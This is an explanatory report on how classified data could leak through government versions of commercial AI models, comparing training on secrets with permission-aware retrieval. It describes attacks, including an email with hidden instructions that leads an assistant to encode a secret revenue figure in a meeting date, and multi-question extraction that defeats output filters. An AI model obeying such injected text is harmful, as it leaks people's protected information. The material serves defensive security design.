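# How sensitive information can leak between government and commercial AI models

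## Background: government copies of commercial AI models

A government deployment of a commercial AI model is a copy or version of that model that runs for government users in an environment approved for their data. In the United States, soldiers and civil servants use versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on restricted networks, while the companies that make them offer closely related models to the public and to businesses. Officials enter information into these systems that the public and many of their own colleagues have no right to see. An unauthorised user is anyone without the right to a given piece of information, whether a member of the public or an official whose clearance covers something else. How an unauthorised user might obtain the information depends largely on how the model acquired it.

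### Training and context

A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues any text it receives. Information can enter its answers through the weights or through that text.

Training stores information in a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The developer has the model predict each next word in a very large body of text, and after every batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The weights come to hold grammar, facts and habits of style. For some passages they hold enough detail for the model to reproduce the text, which researchers call memorisation. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller, specialised set of text, such as an agency's own reports. In both cases, all the documents affect the same weights. Ordinary training does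 not store each document separately, mark it as secret or record who may read it, and every user's questions are processed by all of the model's weights.

Context is the text that a model receives along with a question, such as the earlier conversation or a file the user has uploaded. A frozen model, meaning one whose weights do not change while it is in use, can still use this text for one answer. In retrieval, software finds documents in a separate store and adds them to the context before the model answers. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, the journalist Erik German (2026) describes an analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library of classified reports and passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers, which writes an answer from those passages. Such systems often delete the question and the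 answer when the session ends.

The difference matters because access to a stored document can still be controlled. Software can check the user's rights before fetching it, an administrator can withdraw it later, and it doesn't carry over into the next user's context. Once the model has been trained on the document, the only obvious control left is to restrict who can use the model at all, and anyone who can use it can try to extract the contents. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who now studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the resulting dilemma to German. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," she said, adding that a model given too little cannot do its job.

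Context can also become training data. If a provider keeps a copy of an uploaded file and trains its next model on it, the contents may end up in that model's weights. German lists this among the risks of giving sensitive documents to an ordinary commercial service, along with temporary caches that the provider may be able to see. Using a frozen model prevents this only as long as nobody saves the conversation for later use.

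### Levels, compartments and Impact Levels

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much its disclosure would damage national security. To read a classified document, a person must have the right level of clearance and also need the information for their work, a condition called need to know. Two officials with top secret clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files. For the most sensitive matters, agencies set up compartments, such as the Pentagon's Special Access Programs, which hold information open only to people with both the clearance and the need.

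Controlled unclassified information is the category below the classified levels. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) defines it as sensitive government information that is not classified but requires specific safeguards. Much of the government's paperwork on procurement, planning and personnel can fall into this category.

The Pentagon rates the cloud services that may hold its data by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest rating for sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information up to secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains. Level 7 is less clearly defined. Federal News Network refers to "highly restricted data", while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.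 An Impact Level rates the environment but does not determine who inside it may read which document, so a service can meet the standard for its level and still show one compartment's material to people in another.

The classic rule for computers that hold information at several classification levels is "no reading up, no writing down", which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out for the US Air Force in the 1970s. A user may not read material above their own level, and a user or program with access to material at one level may not write it to a lower one. The ban on writing down is meant to stop a careless official or a planted program from copying a secret into an open file.

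This rule is hard to apply to language models. If a training set includes one top secret report, the weights may carry information from that report, and any answer to a person with a lower clearance could be a write down, even if it looks harmless. A strict reading of the rule would require classifying the whole model at the level of the most sensitive item in its training set. If the set spanned several compartments, only people with access to all of them could use the model, and very few people may have that access.

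### What the Pentagon runs in late 2026

The Pentagon's main AI platform for unclassified work is GenAI.mil. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are at Impact Level 5. Preparing a commercial product for this environment takes time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that work on the ChatGPT version began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it to be running by early July.

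Use of the platform has grown quickly. James Mazol, deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that at the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and the models were "homebrew" ones from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

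In April German described GenAI.mil as a simple chat interface that could not search outside databases of top secret files. One official complained in September that the platform had no connection to their inbox and no programming interface, in an interview for Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. These are limits on usefulness, but they also limit leaks, since a model that receives only what its user pastes in has little of anyone else's information to give away. The platform is moving beyond plain chat, though. By May its users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks in several steps, by the count in the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

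That May announcement mainly concerned classified work. The Pentagon had reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense learned that some of the companies were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave no dates for deployment. In September, Mazol described the expansion as still to come, saying in remarks quoted by Harper that frontier models (the most capable ones) would go onto the secret network SIPR and the top secret network JWICS, and into Special Access Programs. The Pentagon has also discussed training models on classified data, which would be a much larger step than running them on classified networks.

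Until this year, much of the classified work ran on Claude, Anthropic's model. US intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms, such as Palantir's. The relationship broke down when Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found the government's measures unlawful. The Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and that dispute went separately to a federal appeals court in Washington, as Vincent reports. Meanwhile, the government continued moving to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about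 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent.

Michael wanted several suppliers because he saw reliance on one model as a risk in itself, which seems right. But adding suppliers also creates more ways for information to leak, because each one brings its own engineers, software and update process into contact with government data. Each of those contacts needs its own barrier.

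### What the two versions share

Government versions start from the commercial product. Breaking Defense noted in February 2026 that the models for GenAI.mil are all modified versions of the public ones. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers, is also a modified version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), it refuses less often when a user gives it classified material, and it is better at handling intelligence documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. Such changes normally come from further training, so Claude Gov's weights presumably differ from those of the public Claude. The announcement does not specify how much they differ or what data produced the difference.

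Some agencies have used the commercial model itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used ordinary Claude in 2025, found that it refused some prompts, and had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to arrange a suitable version.

When a company copies its base weights onto a restricted government network, the weights bring with them whatever the company trained on, but sharing them does not by itself leak government secrets. Secrets can leak if something moves back out of the network, such as prompts, logs or weights that an agency has fine-tuned on its own data. Shared weights also create a less direct risk, because anyone planning to extract information from the government version can practise on the public one.

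The companies promise most firmly to keep training data separate. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) states that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and is not used to train OpenAI's public or commercial models. But the government and commercial products share application code by design. The Pentagon advertised ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, so a flaw in how the public product separates one user's files from another's could well exist in the military one too.

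The cloud is also partly shared. OpenAI runs ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in government cloud infrastructure, separate from its public service. But the companies that supply such infrastructure, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, also sell computing to everyone else, and Amazon and Palantir hosted Claude for classified use. Within the government environment, many offices share one service as "tenants", meaning separate customers on shared machines.

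The companies differ considerably on staff and access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is running in a national security system. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its limits on use, which were purely contractual.

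OpenAI chose closer involvement for its classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, including classifiers (smaller programs that screen how people use the model), and with the involvement of OpenAI engineers and researchers who hold security clearances. OpenAI presents this as the better protection against misuse, and it may be. But software that screens classified conversations has to process them, and the engineers who maintain it work for a company that also builds commercial models. The announcement does not specify what, if anything, the safety software may send out of the classified environment. Under Anthropic's arrangement, little could flow back to the company, but the company could also do little about misuse.

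### Outward and sideways leaks

An outward leak occurs when information passes from a government deployment to the company, its commercial models or the public. This could happen if a training set includes officials' prompts, a support engineer copies a log to the wrong place, or someone steals weights that an agency has fine-tuned on its own files.

In a sideways leak, information passes between government users who hold different access rights, without any outside breach. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for AI systems, told German what would happen if every analyst had an assistant trained on everything the agency holds: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." In his example, an Iraq analyst has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, and the ordinary rules keep him from seeing them.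 With such an assistant, he could ask for a list of all the agency's assets (its secret human sources) somewhere in Asia and add, "tell me all their real names". Those names are among the agency's most closely guarded secrets, and the request would come from a loyal employee at an approved terminal.

The same question has a different result if the assistant relies on retrieval. The analyst's library contains only documents for his work on Iraq, and the model never trained on the rest, so the assistant finds nothing it can use to answer the question about Asia. This holds only if somebody has sorted the documents and set the access rights correctly. If a report on Chinese sources is in the Iraq library by mistake, the assistant will find it faster than any human reader would.

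Information can cross from one group to another at six places, and a partition has to hold at each of them:

- The training data. Someone must decide which documents and conversations may go into training or fine-tuning, and for which model.
- The weights. A model that has trained on restricted material needs protection at the level of that material, both from theft and from questions by people without the right to the answers.
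- The document store. Retrieval software has to check each user's current rights before it fetches a passage, and the labels on the documents have to be correct.
- The serving computers. The machines that run the model handle many users' contexts in quick succession, and one user's text must not linger in memory or in a cache where another user's session can reach it.
- The logs. Records of prompts, answers and risk scores can be as sensitive as the documents behind them, and they often have different readers, such as support staff and security monitors.
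- The people. Engineers with clearances may work on both sides of the boundary, and officials may prefer the commercial product. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, which is a strong temptation to take the work home.

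## The case for keeping secrets out of the model

One way to keep secrets from leaking through a model's weights is to keep them out of its training data. On this view, an agency should take a commercial model, freeze its weights, run it in a sealed environment and supply classified passages only as context, for one answer at a time. A thief who copied the weights would get roughly what the company already sells to the public, and a user could not extract secrets from them. Ordinary software would protect the classified documents by controlling which users' queries can draw on them, and engineers have decades of experience with such software.

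*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) applies this reasoning extensively in a design for companies that host many tenants on one service. The design assumes that the model may leak anything in its context, so it gives the model only what the current user is already allowed to read. Security then doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and one copy can serve every tenant, which costs much less than running a copy for each. An agency with many compartments would save money in the same way.

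Many of the people who hold this view sell the software. German interviewed the heads of several such firms, including Raymond's Unstructured and Arize AI, which tests and monitors retrieval systems. Ask Sage, which sells the interface that officials use, does about 65 per cent of its business with the Defense Department. The analytics company BigBear.ai bought it for $250 million in November 2025. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, who has since left, put the whole market at about $2 billion. These firms gain if agencies believe that training on secrets is dangerous and retrieval is safe. That doesn't make them wrong, and Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning, reach much the same conclusion about where the checks belong. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, they argue that software must check every user's rights before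 any restricted text reaches a model.

### From a document to an answer

To handle the Iraq analyst's question about US warships in the Persian Gulf, a permission-aware retrieval system has to do most of its work before he asks it.

Software converts the agency's files into searchable text, cuts the text into short passages and attaches labels to each one. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions lists the labels in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*: classification, caveats, source system, compartments and existing access lists. Each passage needs its own copy of the labels because the search returns passages, not whole documents.

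To index the documents, a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. The index needs as much protection as the documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, describes attacks that reconstruct text from stored vectors. Some of these attacks work even on vectors marked as deleted, until the index is rebuilt.

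**Checking rights.** When the analyst logs in, the agency's identity system supplies his clearance and compartments, and nothing he types can change them. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorisation must be deterministic and stay outside the language model. If other people will see the answer, the check must cover them too. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a design for an assistant's memory in which an item enters the context only if every current viewer is allowed to see it. If the software can't identify a viewer, it admits only public items.

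**Filtering and searching.** The software limits the search to passages the analyst may read and looks for the ones closest to his question. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for a user u, a question q and a store D as

{d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where θ is a threshold of relevance and P is the access policy. Ordinary search tests only relevance. In Arceo and Narsing's experiments, search without the policy test leaked another tenant's data in 98 to 100 per cent of probes.

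The software puts the passages and the question in the model's context. The model then answers with the ship count, ideally citing the reports so the analyst can check them.

Federal News Network's contributor wants logs to record who asked what, which model ran, what data the system retrieved and which filters it applied. The answer and the log also need labels. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped which part of a model's output, so the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. If the model's inputs for the ship count included a secret report and a passage from a naval compartment, both restrictions apply to the count, even if the number came from only one of them.

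Deleting a session removes the secret from the model's environment but not from the agency's records, because the agency usually has to keep the audit log.

An agency can keep all its passages in one index and rely on the labels, or give each group its own store. Wilcom prefers a single index because separate "bins" duplicate data and lose context. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate stores as strong protection for the most sensitive material but warns that their number can grow quickly. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access, too many to give each its own store. It seems sensible to use separate stores for the Special Access Programs and labels for the rest.

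### Why the filter belongs before the search

If an agency lets the model see everything and filters secrets out of its answers, the model can still express a secret in words that no filter will recognise. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which Bob, an outsider, emails Alice a message with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that day of the month. Alice asks her email assistant to draft a reply. It finds the figure, $7 million, in her files and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it. A filter that searches the draft for financial data finds only a date. Checking access rights before retrieval would have stopped the leak, if the check covered Bob's rights as well as Alice's.

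Liu and colleagues measured how much protected information gets past a filter on a model's output. Their filter removed any run of text that matched a protected source, and it cut the copying of long passages to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each follow-up to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one small open model. After one question the attacker had recovered only 3.3 per cent, so a one-question test would have made the filter look quite good.

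Many systems search the whole store, then filter out whatever the user is not allowed to see before passing the results to the model. If the filter works, the model never receives the forbidden passages, but the search has already fetched them. In one experiment in the survey, this design exposed unauthorised material in 86.1 per cent of queries.

Even a filter that works perfectly at this point can leak information. Suppose the software always fetches the twenty closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones. A user who receives only three can infer that the store holds seventeen others on his subject. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that much more can leak, because hidden records affect how long a search takes and how it scores the results. Espiritu and Cash used these effects to reconstruct hidden records in widely used database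 software, and they call filtering after the search "fundamentally flawed" where users can run rich queries. A plain chat window would reveal less to an attacker, since it shows no scores and limits the queries a user can run.

Filtering before the search does far better in tests. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, enforced access rights inside the database and eliminated leakage between tenants in a collection of 50,000 documents. In Liu's tests on 10,000 artificial conversation histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, while search without access rights put forbidden items in 82 per cent of its contexts. These results deserve some caution because researchers in this field nearly always test their own defences, and 108 of the 118 papers in the survey report an improvement. Liu's experiment also assumed that the software knew who was present and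 had recorded every item's audience correctly. Still, the absence of leaks is not surprising, since a passage excluded from the search can't appear in its results.

### Non-interference

The property such a system aims for is called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a standard formulation. A system is secure if a user would see the same outputs when the full sequence of commands is rerun without those from people who must not influence that user. Rushby preferred this to rules like Bell and LaPadula's because those describe a mechanism, and a badly designed system can satisfy them as written and still leak. Non-interference restricts what users can observe, whatever the mechanism.

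For a retrieval system, documents can take the place of commands. Let D be a document store and let R(u, D) be the passages in it that user u may read. Let A(u, q, D) be the answer to question q, which is random because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. The system satisfies non-interference if, for every user u, every question q and every pair of stores D and D′:

if R(u, D) = R(u, D′), then Pr[A(u, q, D) = a] = Pr[A(u, q, D′) = a] for every possible answer a.

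In words, if two stores agree on everything the user may read, his answers have the same distribution under both.

A frozen model with a correct filter meets this condition. The company fixed the weights W without using the store, so they are the same under D and D′. The search covers only R(u, D), so the passages K it returns depend only on q and R(u, D). The answer depends only on W, q and K. If R(u, D) = R(u, D′), then W, q and K are the same under both stores, and so is the distribution of answers. The proof holds for every question, including attempts to trick the model. It also extends to a whole conversation, since each earlier exchange has the same distribution under both stores.

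Now suppose the Iraq analyst asks for the real names of the agency's assets somewhere in Asia. Let D contain reports with the names, and let D′ be the store of an agency that has no assets there. He isn't allowed to read those reports, so the two stores look identical to him. The system finds nothing relevant in either case, and the model answers that it has found nothing or perhaps makes up names. He learns nothing from invented names, because the model would have been just as likely to invent them if the agency had no assets there. He can't even learn whether the assets exist, as he could from a system that found the reports and then refused to show them.

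A model trained on the store fails the test. Its weights are a function of the documents, W = T(D), where T is the training process. Training on D makes the words of the source reports more probable, so T(D) and T(D′) differ, and so will their answers to some questions. The analyst's rights haven't changed, but a report he may not read now affects what he sees. The difference may be too small for him to exploit, but the model still fails because non-interference is a yes-or-no property. How much a determined user could recover is a separate, empirical question.

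Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee for trained models. The developer adds random noise during training so that removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε = 0, the guarantee is equivalent to non-interference, but the model learns nothing from the records. Bhatt and colleagues object that useful models often need a large ε, and that the standard guarantee protects single records, while an organisation's secrets are usually spread across many related ones.

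The proof for the frozen model depends on conditions that are easy to miss. Many search engines give more weight to a word that is rare across the whole index, so a hidden document can change the order of the visible ones. Liu's design keeps forbidden items out of the context but does not remove this influence. Removing it would require separate word statistics for each audience. Hidden documents must also not affect response times, because "what the user sees" includes how long he waits. Later versions of the model must not be trained on government conversations, and the only assurance of this is the company's promise. The software also has to work as designed, which actual retrieval products have not always done.

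### Missing and wrong labels

The filter can only be as good as the labels. If someone mislabels a report on Chinese sources as a report on Iraq, the system can give it to the Iraq analyst. That exposes the sources, even though non-interference still holds with respect to the labels.

In a test by Liu and colleagues, 12.5 per cent of labels were missing and unlabelled documents were treated as open. The model again copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5 per cent of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed prevents this leak, but it hides them from people who need them and does not help when a label is wrong.

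In August 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for ideas to replace its manual process for labelling classified information. Its notice described hundreds of officials with authority to classify information, outdated programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. On 5 October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department is to begin a small deployment within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials have made.

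Such a system could improve the labels on which retrieval depends. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with information that people over-protect, under-protect or mislabel. He also warned that an AI system might misclassify information faster. A mistake in how ACME applies a rule could spread across the department, while an official who misreads the same rule may mislabel only the documents they handle. ACME will also need strong protection because it will have to process documents before anyone has decided who may read them. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use. Even when a document's classification level is correct, a retrieval filter must also account for who needs the document.

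Defenders of retrieval can reply that bad labels threaten every system that holds secrets. A misfiled report in an ordinary shared folder is also open to the wrong people, even if they are slower to find it. A better reply is that an administrator who notices the error can correct the label before the next search, whereas a new label would remove nothing from the weights of a model trained on the report. This is persuasive for errors that someone notices, but an agency may never discover many others.

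### Documents that add up to a secret

Even if every document is labelled correctly, harmless facts can reveal a secret in combination. For example, an unclassified fuel order, leave calendar and notice about harbour pilots might together reveal the date on which a warship sails. US rules address this through classification by compilation. NASA's version, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Those standards come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which prescribed a uniform system for classifying national security information.

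A language model is good at finding such connections. A post on a Canisius University blog describes a test in which ChatGPT received two short articles about invented creatures, Omigars and Drevils, and a question that required both. ChatGPT replied that Omigars might not welcome the Drevils' barking, which neither article states. The post's military example combines reports of troop movements, readings from a sensor in the same area and technical documents about the sensor. Older inference programs worked from a limited set of rules that people had written and could check, but nobody can list every conclusion a language model might draw.

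Non-interference gives no protection when the analyst may read every item. The answers he gets may then depend on all of them, so a conclusion drawn from the items breaks no rule about hidden documents. Combining the labels doesn't help either, because a combination of unclassified labels is still "unclassified". Someone has to recognise that the combined information is more sensitive than its parts.

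One proposal is to have a model at a higher classification level check the answers of a model at a lower one. But the Canisius post points out that if the checker finds top secret information in an answer from a secret system, the secret system now holds top secret information, and the agency must take it offline and clean it. An agency could also forbid certain kinds of documents from appearing in the same context, but only for combinations that somebody has foreseen, and a patient user could get around the rule by asking about each part in a separate session.

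Defenders point out that a human analyst with the same documents could draw the same conclusion, and that the government has always faced this risk. But the work involved used to offer some protection, and an assistant removes much of that work. Retrieval still limits the damage more than training does. It can combine only what one user may read, and the log records which passages went into each answer, so a reviewer can look for dangerous combinations afterwards. A model trained on the whole store could combine material from every compartment and would leave no such record.

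### Harding's dilemma

The remaining objection is that a model without the secrets may not be good enough, a dilemma Harding called "kind of a Catch-22" in her interview with German. Retrieval is meant to resolve this by supplying information only when a user needs it, but a model given information this way is not quite equivalent to one trained on it.

A search returns a handful of passages that resemble the question. This works well for a ship count, which probably appears in a single report. It works less well if the answer is a pattern spread across ten thousand reports, or if the analyst doesn't know what to ask for. A model that wasn't trained on an agency's code names and abbreviations may also misinterpret the passages it receives. Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval, and note that fine-tuning can reduce the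 context a model needs, which makes each answer cheaper. They regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning. Their employer sells a fine-tuning product, so both approaches have advocates with a commercial interest.

Compartments themselves cause some of the lost capability. If the Iraq analyst isn't cleared to read a report on Chinese missile exports, a permission-aware system will not show it to him, even if it would explain something he has seen. A model trained on everything might make the connection, but only by giving him information he isn't allowed to have. The agency can fix this by widening his access, with or without AI.

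The filter seems to do little harm to searches of the material a user may read, and can even improve them. Liu measured how much of the relevant, permitted material appeared among the top five results. The share was 0.30 higher with the filter than with a search of everything, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the list. Arceo and Narsing likewise found that dropping forbidden passages after the search makes the results worse as the store grows. Both findings concern only search, though, and a system can find the right passages and still analyse them badly.

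Retrieval also lets an agency replace its model easily. When a better commercial model is released, the agency can connect it to the same document store, whereas an agency that fine-tuned its old model on secrets would have to fine-tune the new one too. If commercial models improve quickly, a new model with good retrieval and no further training may well outperform an older one fine-tuned on the agency's files. But that depends on the task, and firms that sell retrieval are not the best judges because they have a financial interest in the answer.

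An agency that keeps secrets out of the model can still train it on some internal material. Bhatt and colleagues would let a user have a fine-tuned model if he is allowed to read every document in its training set. The agency could therefore use documents open to all its staff to teach a model its abbreviations, report formats and routine procedures, and leave the names of sources in the store. Keeping secrets out is harder when the useful knowledge is itself secret and cannot be reduced to a few passages.

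## The case for training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could read such data but not be trained on it, according to a summary by The Decoder. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work, on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with the right clearances. The Pentagon wanted to test how well models performed with unclassified data before it moved on to classified data.

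The disclosure came from a US defence official and described a plan. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* described the plan as not very surprising, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already called for an "AI-first" force. The military would use separate copies of the models, so the classified data would not enter the weights of the products the companies sell to everyone else.

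The Decoder calls this the first time that sensitive intelligence would go into the models themselves. That may be right for large commercial language models, but agencies have some experience with models whose weights are secret. Amaya and McDonald (2025) write in *Securing Sensitive AI* that data scientists across the federal government are training AI on intelligence imagery, sensor feeds and operational records. Both work for the contractor ECS, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

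### What has happened since March

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly that any training on classified data has begun. In May the Department of War announced deployment agreements with eight companies, but the announcement does not mention training. In September Vincent described the models then coming into use as "military-tuned", which could mean only that they refuse fewer requests.

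The Pentagon's contracts suggest that AI companies may train models on classified data, but they do not prove it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, which lists the "refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this document was a draft, but the same heading appears in OpenAI's agreement of 27 February for classified networks, where the government blacked out all the text below it. Refinement may include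 training on classified data, or it may mean only testing and adjusting a model with unclassified examples.

Other decisions have made the plan easier to carry out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, lets agencies use customised versions of commercial AI where the ordinary product does not suit their security or mission needs. It also orders a roadmap for high-security advanced computing sites. The public text does not mention training on classified data, though it provides for a classified annex. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos will run an AI cloud for intelligence and defence inside data centres accredited as SCIFs, secure facilities for handling the most closely held intelligence. The plan requires facilities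 of this kind, although these data centres may be used only to run models, even if they are capable of training them.

A shortage of chips could hold the plan back. In May, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the CIA and the NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified cloud networks because those networks lacked the Nvidia chips the models need. The White House had approved a $9 billion request, which Congress still had to grant, and was redirecting another $800 million in the meantime. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, but an agency without enough chips to run models will have few to spare for fine-tuning them.

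### Why the knowledge might have to be in the weights

The argument for the plan begins with the value of the data. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among the advantages that no other military can replicate. Hegseth, who signed the strategy in January, added, "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it." On this view, training a model on data from its own forces and agencies would give the United States an advantage that rivals could not get by buying or copying a good commercial model.

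A model can also use classified data through retrieval, so the case for training depends on tasks that retrieval does badly. Recognising things in images and signals is probably the clearest example. A model needs training on thousands of labelled examples to tell a camouflaged missile launcher from a lorry in a radar image, and a few similar images in its context are a poor substitute. Retrieval also cannot find the right images unless the small model that indexes the store already represents such images well. The same problem can arise with text. If the indexing model was not trained on text containing an agency's code names, it may represent a report as unrelated to the questions the report answers, and the search will then miss it.

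Training may also help a model flag things nobody has asked about. An analyst who has read ten years of reports on a port notices when a tanker fails to appear, even if no report mentions its absence. Someone using a search tool has to know what to look for, but a model that has learned what usually happens at the port might flag the missing tanker unprompted. It is uncertain whether today's language models acquire this kind of judgement from fine-tuning, and the public evidence on the plan does not resolve the question.

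*DOMBA* (2024), a proposal for language models with access control, also starts from the premise that a model needs enough restricted data in its training set to be highly useful to an organisation. It argues that the designer's job is then to limit what each user can get out of the model. Defenders of retrieval reject the premise that this training data is necessary, and the available measurements only partly resolve the disagreement.

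An experiment in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) supports training on classified data. The researchers treated 50 Reddit forums as separate security domains and compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning on posts from them. The fine-tuned version predicted the text significantly better. The gain could be smaller for a modern commercial model, which is far larger than GPT-2 and starts with much more knowledge. Predicting the next word of a forum post is also a very different task from judging an intelligence report.

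In a project closer to the Pentagon's purpose, the US Army fine-tuned open models, whose weights anyone can download, on unclassified, publicly released military text. The resulting model, TRACLM, has a "clear ability to generate accurate, Army-specific text", according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), but it still produces false statements, and its developers advise users to check everything. The developers also wanted to restrict access to rankings of models on their military tests, partly because open rankings could show adversaries which models know the most. No public measurement of a language model trained on classified text seems to exist, and if the Pentagon reasons the same way about secret training, the public may never see how much the training helps.

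There is also good evidence for letting a model look up sensitive text instead of training on it. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem with copyright. They trained a model only on text that carried little legal risk, such as old books and government documents, and put riskier text in a separate store that the model could consult. The model performed poorly on subjects that its training text did not cover, but access to the store closed 90 per cent of the gap between it and a model trained on a much broader collection. If the same holds for classified text, looking it up may provide most of the benefit of training on it. However, the experiment tested how well models predict text, and the model could search the whole store, whereas an analyst with access to one compartment could search only a small part of the Pentagon's store.

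Many military users would not need either method, because most of the department's work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting (Fortune, 2026). A model like TRACLM can learn the Army's vocabulary from open documents. The case for training on classified data therefore looks much stronger for a model used by a unit that interprets satellite images than for a general assistant offered to three million people.

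### Mehta's assessment

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks that if the Pentagon sets the system up well, there is little danger that secrets will reach the internet or return to the company. He considers leaks between parts of the department the larger risk, because groups with different access rights might share one trained model.

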